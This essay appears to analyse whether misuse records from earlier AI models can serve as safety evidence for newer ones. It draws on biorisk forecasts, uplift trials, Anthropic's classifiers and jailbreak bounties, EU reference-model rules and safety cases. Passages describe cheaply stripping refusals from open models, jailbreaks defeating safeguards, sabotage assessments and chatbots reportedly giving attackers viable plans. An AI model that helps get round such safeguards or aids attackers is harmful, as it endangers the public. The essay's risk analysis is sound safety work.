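The experts' median risk forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if the strongest models also stayed closed, companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. At 0.4%, r is about 1.3, so most of the misuse evidence from earlier models would still count. But none of these safeguards is fully in place. Open-weight models follow closed ones within months, and the US government hasn't finished its screening framework.

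### The test fell five years early

Most of the participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Someone who used the experts' dates to decide which records to pool would have put the models of 2024 and 2026 on the same side of the threshold.

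If the conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%, five times the first panel's baseline estimate of 0.3%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, the median was again 0.3%. This was despite a slightly broader definition of the event, which included outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The second panel may have expected good safeguards, or its members may have been less worried people. The first panel may also have imagined that a model able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

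Participants in the second survey also forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so their predictions could be checked. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although the groups were small enough for chance to explain the differences between them.

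Forecasters expected AI progress on a written test to take years longer than it did, but they overestimated how much AI would help people with laboratory work. A single correction for their bias therefore wouldn't work, and these errors don't show whether their forecasts about epidemics are right.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial with newer models would change the forecast. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without, the median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. In the first case, a success rate five times as high made an epidemic only about 2.3 times as likely. The forecasters seem to think that much of the risk lies in steps a trial doesn't cover, or doesn't depend on novices. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which would also lower the ratio.

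They also did not expect such a result soon. After learning the outcome of the real trial, they thought 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Linear interpolation between their risk estimates for success rates of 5% and 25% gives a risk of about 0.42% at 11%, so r is 1.4 between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2030. This is the strongest quantitative case anyone has made for applying the old biological record to newer models, at least for novices, but the method's last forecast about AI ability was off by five years.

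### Small panels and wide disagreement

In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk below 0.005% and a quarter put it above 1%, a 200-fold difference that the medians don't show. This disagreement matters less here because forecasters with very different estimates of absolute risk can still agree that some ability would multiply it by five. However, dividing one group median by another doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' individual ratios, so it would help to publish those ratios alongside the medians.

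Forecasts fell slightly after participants learned the trial's result. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median went from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed a lot, but participants had by then seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may come from imitation.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a lower median risk, 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after. This is only mild evidence for the less alarming figures, because people who are good at predicting undergraduates' success in cell culture may not be good at predicting terrorism. Nobody can check whether they are, since there have been no epidemics of this kind to score forecasts against.

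### From test results to annual risk

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, have tried to make the connection between tests and risk explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, argues that developers' tests don't show how much a worrying result should raise the estimated risk of an attack. It proposes a simple model that combines historical cases, expert estimates and the rates of comparable past events.

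The model's input is the increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can do the biological work when they have AI, which a trial could measure. If AI raised that share by ten percentage points, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% in the full paper, or from 0.1% to 0.6% in GovAI's online summary. The summary's figures are at least a third lower, but the risk rises by a similar factor in both versions (6.7 in the paper and 6 in the summary). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, which are highly uncertain.

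Hong and colleagues' volunteers were mostly undergraduates, so their trial comes close to measuring that input. The researchers found no improvement, which would put r near 1 for the models of mid-2025. But the upper end of their confidence interval was 2.62 times the control group's success rate. Applied to a baseline of 6.6%, that is about 17%, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. Their trial, the largest public one done in a laboratory, therefore can't quite exclude the change that would multiply the risk six or seven times in GovAI's model.

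The table calculates the same bound using the forecasts, again assuming four clean years on older models and three clean months on a new one.

| Source | Assumption | Annual risk | Implied r | Worth of the four old years | Upper bound, events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches the top virologists on the test | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5 | 10 months | 2.9 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.3% to 1.25% | 4.2 | 12 months | 2.5 |
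| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.3% to 0.4% | 1.3 | 3 years | 0.92 |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices' success with AI rises from 5% to 25% | 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 21 months | 1.5 |
| Parry and colleagues | It rises from 5% to 50% | 0.3% to 1.3% | 4.3 | 11 months | 2.6 |
| GovAI's full paper | Ten points more undergraduates can do the work | 0.15% to 1.0% | 6.7 | 7 months | 3.5 |

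Every value is below 7, far from the 110 in the ten-step project example. The people surveyed may have good reasons for giving low estimates, such as scarce materials and the small number of people who want to cause an epidemic. They may also have been thinking in averages. If some of them expected no change and others a 50-fold jump, the median would be a modest rise that few of them expected. Such a median would be a poor guide if a threshold exists.

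### Models of cyber risk

Cyber misuse is easier to model because there are more past attacks to learn from. Even so, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) rejects converting AI ability directly into risk as infeasible, because the links between them are too complex. The researchers instead break a scenario into parameters and ask experts to estimate the important ones, given the hardest tasks that an AI model can solve. In a Delphi study, the experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. The method depends on experts making a bold guess about what else a model could do if it could solve tasks of that difficulty. The first biology panel had to make the same kind of guess about a model that could pass the virology test.

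*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives results for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks AI could do, so r was above 1 at each step up. The researchers also tried using language models in place of the experts. For the probabilities in the risk model, the language models' estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away.

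A new leading model appears about every seven weeks, which is too fast for panels of specialists, but a developer could rerun a panel of simulated stand-ins for every release. However, the stand-ins' estimates of total risk sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, so comparing two neighbouring models could produce an r below 1 that came from noise. The researchers also warn that the stand-ins resemble the more conservative experts and may underestimate total risk.

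All of these exercises cover only harms that somebody thought to ask about, so they provide no baseline, conditional forecast or r for a scenario that nobody has written down. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts", and that inferring future risks only from past experience makes this worse. They propose a process called dark speculation, in which one part generates and refines catastrophic scenarios and another estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would.

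### Which model a first attack would use

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026). A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out why. This one examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

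In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says he expects the first major AI event to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model. He and his colleagues count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper thinks the full set of safeguards available for a closed model works well against consistent misuse, but open models lack most of them. Removing an open model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and he says about 15,000 such uncensored models are already on Hugging Face.

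If attackers are least likely to use well-guarded flagship models, then the record people most like to cite, years without a catastrophe on those models, is the least useful. The danger from a given level of ability would also arrive late. Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, so an ability that first appeared in a closed model in June would reach people who face no monitoring around December. Six months without an event in between would give an upper bound of six events a year, and those months would come from the safer period before open models had the ability.

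He applied this reasoning to cyberattacks and predicted that an open model would be as capable as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026. This agrees with AISI's estimate of a lag of four to seven months. People can check this forecast almost at once, unlike a 0.3% chance of an epidemic. His forecast of harm is less precise. He expects credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

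Casper's prediction about poorly safeguarded models is harder to test as stated. If terrorists succeeded using a closed model, that would look like proof that its safeguards were poor. To avoid this, someone would have to specify beforehand which models count as poorly safeguarded, perhaps by their scores on attacks like Gray Swan's.

There is also evidence that terrorists use the best-known AI products. Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). In the text that Homeland Security News Wire republished, she says they had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve their weapons, tactics and security. She also cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for attacks.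 Safeguards that work well against requests about viruses may work much less well against requests about conventional violence, so a single rating of a model's safeguards won't fit every harm.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, r stays small from one generation to the next, and each generation's record is a fair guide to the next one's. Juelich's interviews partly support this, since most of the help she describes was incremental and none of it had led to a mass-casualty attack on the scale that AI safety experts fear. But she thinks small gains can add up to new abilities, and former members told her that AI had been important in learning to weaponise drones.

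Her work also suggests that the misuse record for earlier models may be incomplete. The group began using AI in 2023, but she did her interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. An analyst who counted 2023 and 2024 as years without misuse by this group would have been wrong, and would not have found out for two years or more.

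## How developers and regulators reuse evidence from earlier models

Developers and regulators often apply evidence about one AI model to another, because testing every model from scratch would take too long and cost too much. Most of them apply evidence of safety only to weaker models. If a strong model is safe behind certain safeguards, a weaker model behind the same safeguards should be safe too, because an attacker could do less with it, but evidence that a weak model is safe doesn't cover a stronger one. Evidence of danger, such as a positive result in an uplift trial, applies to stronger models instead.

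### How Anthropic sorts its models

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has required stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers about biology, for every model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4. It ranks models with automated tests. According to its February 2026 risk report, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 have the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 and older models have only baseline protections, as does Haiku 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4 but which Anthropic judges less capable.

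Anthropic reserves uplift trials for its weaker models. This makes sense for each separate decision about safeguards, because a model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards whatever a trial would find. But it also leaves Anthropic without a directly comparable measure of how much more its strongest models would help a novice than Opus 4 did. That measure is close to the risk ratio needed to apply Opus 4's misuse record to those models.

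The company considers the weaker models safe because they could give attackers little help even without safeguards, and the stronger ones safe because the safeguards work. Neither argument covers a model that is more capable than Sonnet 4 but has no classifiers, because the argument for Opus 4.6 depends on its classifiers and the argument for Sonnet 4 depends on that model's limited abilities.

Capability rankings also depend on the test. On one long virology task, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, higher than the generally stronger Opus 4.6, and Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4. To account for this, Anthropic reports the higher score whenever another model in the group did better. Someone who relied only on the overall ranking could miss a generally weaker model that is better at one dangerous skill.

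Even a single model can have different safeguards for different customers. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. Claude Gov, a version for US government users with security clearances, runs without the classifiers, and Anthropic said it didn't monitor how people used it. These customers are much less likely than the general public to include terrorists. Still, a clean record from the public version comes from use with classifiers, which these customers don't have.

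### Reasoning from an older model to a newer one

Anthropic sometimes uses evidence from an earlier model to assess a newer one. To judge whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's own work, it drew on its experience with Opus 4.5, which it had already used widely. It argued that the two models differed only moderately, and that experience with one model can "at least partially inform" expectations about the next when both have similar designs and scales of training. This argument concerns the model's own conduct, not misuse, and the similarity it assumes can soon disappear. Within two months, Mythos Preview finished a simulated cyberattack that Opus 4.6 had never finished.

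For misuse, the company relies more on the record of its safeguards than on that of its models. It introduced the stronger classifiers in May 2025 and offers outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 have taken part each month. The company had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, but by February 2026 it knew of none. This record covers several models, and pooling it is reasonable because the classifiers are separate from the models they guard.

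The record has weak points, though. Anthropic has changed the classifiers repeatedly, although it generally runs a dedicated bounty programme before significant changes. It also took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that hackers reported privately.

A more serious problem is Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would make a brief jailbreak of little use. A stronger model might give the same help in one long session, and Anthropic says it can't take a confident view on this. If stronger models do work faster, classifiers that fail equally often would give less protection with a new model than with the old one.

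### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has written downward transfer into its rules. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. These companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named on the code's safety and security chapter.

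The Code normally requires a full risk assessment before release. A company can skip parts of the assessment if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it could skip parts of the assessment for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
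2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, but a company would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The Code sets no minimum time on the market for a reference model, so a newly assessed model can become one as soon as the AI Office has its report. A model that had been on sale for one week in July 2025 meets the first condition just as well as one that had been on sale for two years. By the formula used earlier, a week with no recorded events is consistent with up to about 156 events a year. A serious incident could disqualify a model under the third condition, because it could be a reason to think the risks unacceptable, but a record without incidents isn't enough to qualify one.

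The new model must then meet three conditions relative to the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model causes the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. It has to leave a margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

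In return, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It may not need to publish a summary of its report either. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report at least every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. It must still monitor the model and report serious incidents.

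A model that leads the field is very unlikely to qualify, because it will usually score higher than any reference model on at least some relevant benchmarks. The provision suits smaller, cheaper versions of existing models and new models that improve only in ways unrelated to the risk.

It's less clear whether a model that qualified in this way can be the reference for the next one. Arguably it can't, because it skipped parts of the full assessment and so hasn't completed it. On a looser reading it can, and a company could then measure each model's minor gains against the previous model instead of the original.

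If a model no longer qualifies as a reference model, the company relying on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a model after the reason for checking it less has gone. The company may have to act sooner, because a serious incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update its report within a reasonable time.

### Safety cases built on inability

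A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It usually breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and their colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI safety institute present a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

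A developer using the template starts with the easiest ways a model might help an attacker, such as enabling a non-expert to find flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then tests the model on proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles. If the model can't help with the easiest scenarios, it probably can't help with harder ones.

For the next model, the developer can reuse much of the reasoning, including the list of scenarios and the argument that the puzzles are good proxies. The test results apply only to models that are no more capable than the one tested. Once a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer use the inability argument for it, and the earlier models' misuse record also becomes much less useful.

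The template treats unfamiliar kinds of attack differently, since developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues note that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks, and that it was speculative whether future ones might. They don't consider this record sufficient, and want evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can respond effectively.

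This caution was justified. Anthropic's September 2026 cases still involved no entirely novel technique, so the record held up on that narrow point, but attackers used familiar techniques with far fewer people. A developer that watched only for unfamiliar attacks would have missed this change.

### Safety cases built on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* deals with a model that has already failed the inability test. Its hypothetical developer argues that safeguards reduce the model's risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. The developer estimates risk as

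R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience.

Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing attackers down, and the developer hires a red team to measure the delay. Suppose an attacker using the unprotected model would have a 10% chance of success after 100 days, and getting around the safeguards for the same requests takes another 50 days. The attacker then reaches a 10% chance only after 150 days, and many attackers would have given up by then. The model's uplift is the risk with the safeguards in place minus the risk that would exist if the developer didn't release the model.

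The formula's estimates of a, D and f(t) mostly carry over to a new model, since they depend more on people and the outside world than on the model. Developers need new tests to estimate the chance of success with the unprotected model. The time needed to evade safeguards can carry over if the developer keeps the same safeguards and the new model is no easier to trick.

The developer in the example also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a month is quick enough. The risk takes that long because a novice's project is slow, and a stronger model could speed it up. A developer that kept the one-month promise without rerunning the simulation would be relying on a safety margin calculated for a weaker model.

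The case covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so even if it is sound, it is not evidence about what an expert or a well-funded group could do with the same model.

### Whether an update invalidates the evidence

In aviation, engineers can certify a system and then freeze it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't work for AI, because developers keep changing their systems through retraining, fresh data and new tools, and these changes "invalidate static evidence". A business that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model has changed.

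"Invalidate" is too strong if it means that the old evidence becomes worthless. Lee and colleagues themselves give an example in which someone infers that a new version of a language model is safe because two previous versions have been used safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. They caution that this inference depends on how well the evidence represents real conditions and can't guarantee future behaviour. They also want data from real use to be recent and traceable to a particular version, but many misuse records don't meet that standard.

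The example has a larger gap for misuse because it doesn't compare the models' dangerous abilities. A developer following it would check that the new model's safety scores are no lower than the earlier model's, whereas the EU's provision requires that its capability scores be no higher. A typical new release could easily pass the first check and fail the second. If a model refuses harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor but is much better at hacking, an attacker can do more damage each time a refusal fails. A year of safe use of the earlier model would therefore be much stronger evidence that the new version is safe if the new version also passed the EU's check.

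### What should trigger a re-examination

The Code requires a developer to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. The developer must update its report if one of these conditions occurs or if something else seriously undermines those reasons. Many of the possible triggers don't involve a new model. The table combines examples from the Code, Anthropic's plans and the safeguards case.

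| Change | Source | What it puts in doubt | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training, new tools or more computing power per request | Code | Capability tests | Estimates of how many people want to attack |
| A universal jailbreak becomes public | Anthropic, safeguards case | Safeguard tests | Capability tests |
| Attackers need less time with the model | Anthropic | The assumption that there is time to respond | Estimates of the damage from an attack |
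| A serious incident or near miss with a similar model | Code | The judgement that the risk is acceptable | Capability tests |
| Better testing methods | Code | Earlier low scores | Earlier high scores |

Under the Code, a developer may have to reopen its assessment of a model after an incident involving a similar one, even a competitor's, but a lack of such incidents doesn't relax any of its duties. Developers must consider historical incident data as general background, alongside forecasts and market analyses, but they must still evaluate the new model itself.

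Re-examining a model is useful only if the developer can act on the result, and the developer can do little once people have downloaded the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore think the safety case for an open model may need more foresight from the start.

### Marginal risk against the previous model

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. A developer can use its own previous model as the baseline, which is convenient because the developer has already tested that model and can run the same tests on the new one, but this baseline changes with every release.

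If each release makes serious misuse 10% more likely than the one before, the risk after twelve releases is 1.1^12, or about 3.1 times the starting level. The developer could truthfully describe each increase as small. Anthropic released eight models between May 2025 and February 2026, so a company could make twelve releases in little more than a year, though not all of them would be its strongest model yet.

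Tests are also unlikely to detect such small steps. If 6% of novices complete a task with the old model and 6.6% with the new one, researchers would need about 26,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After twelve such increases of 10% each, the success rate would be about 19%, and a comparison with the original model would need only about 100 people per model. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could therefore find no significant difference at any of the twelve steps, even though the success rate had tripled.

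A fixed baseline avoids this problem. If no model may be more than 1.5 times as risky as the original, the fifth release, at 1.61 times, would exceed the limit. The Code's risk tiers can work similarly, since companies define them by what a model can do rather than by how much it has improved.

Anthropic's February report uses a different baseline, defining marginal risk as the risk its models add to that of other developers' systems. Risk can compound under this baseline too. If two companies take turns releasing models, each adding 10% to the risk of the other's latest model, the risk is again 3.1 times as high after six releases each.

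### The case for marginal baselines

Marginal baselines are still reasonable because a developer decides only whether to release its own model. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects nobody and deprives ordinary users of its benefits. The Code accepts this reasoning for theft. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

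Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack, but this number largely cancels out in a comparison of two models available to the same people. Lee and colleagues add that many AI systems replace people or software that nobody formally certified as safe. "No worse than baseline" is therefore sometimes the only standard available.

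Comparing a new model with what is already available can show that the model is acceptable only if the baseline risk was acceptable. A few years without a catastrophe can't establish this when catastrophes are rare. A developer's earlier releases may also help create the alternatives that make its next release look harmless. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that its models may speed up competitors, who can copy the models' answers, learn from leaked ideas or benefit from the investment that its success attracts.

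Anthropic tries to deal with this by also judging absolute risk, which it defines as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. For known chemical and biological weapons, it judged both the marginal and the absolute risk to be "very low but not negligible". The absolute judgement is a useful check because a developer can't lower it by pointing to a more reckless competitor. But Anthropic doesn't express it as a number, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the risk has risen by, say, 10% since the last report.

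### The evidence dilemma

Every rule about reusing evidence also determines what a developer may do while the evidence about a new model is incomplete. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting too long is dangerous, but measures that governments or companies take early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic required strong safeguards against the production of known biological weapons, despite "significant uncertainty" about how much its models would really help. It didn't require the same safeguards for novel weapons because it judged that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to warrant them, though it continued to monitor its models' abilities. It said that broader blocking could seriously harm useful life sciences research. By September it had extended its biological safeguards.

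Waiting on novel weapons was reasonable only because Anthropic could still test each new model before releasing it. Under the Code, companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain how their models may change over the next six months. Such estimates can easily be wrong, as AISI's forecasts of cyber progress were, but they make it harder for a company to assume that a clean record will continue.

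Under its policy for choosing which threats to focus on, Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. The past record alone would put biological weapons low on the list because, as Anthropic notes, terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons, and with limited casualties.

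It still gives biological weapons high priority because a lack of knowledge and skill has held attackers back and AI could remove that barrier, a single success could be catastrophic, and there may be few early warning signs. If past attacks were rare because attackers lacked expertise, that rarity is poor evidence about the risk from a model that supplies it.

Anthropic is less worried about chemical weapons, partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. This makes waiting for evidence less dangerous, because some of it would probably appear before the worst harm.
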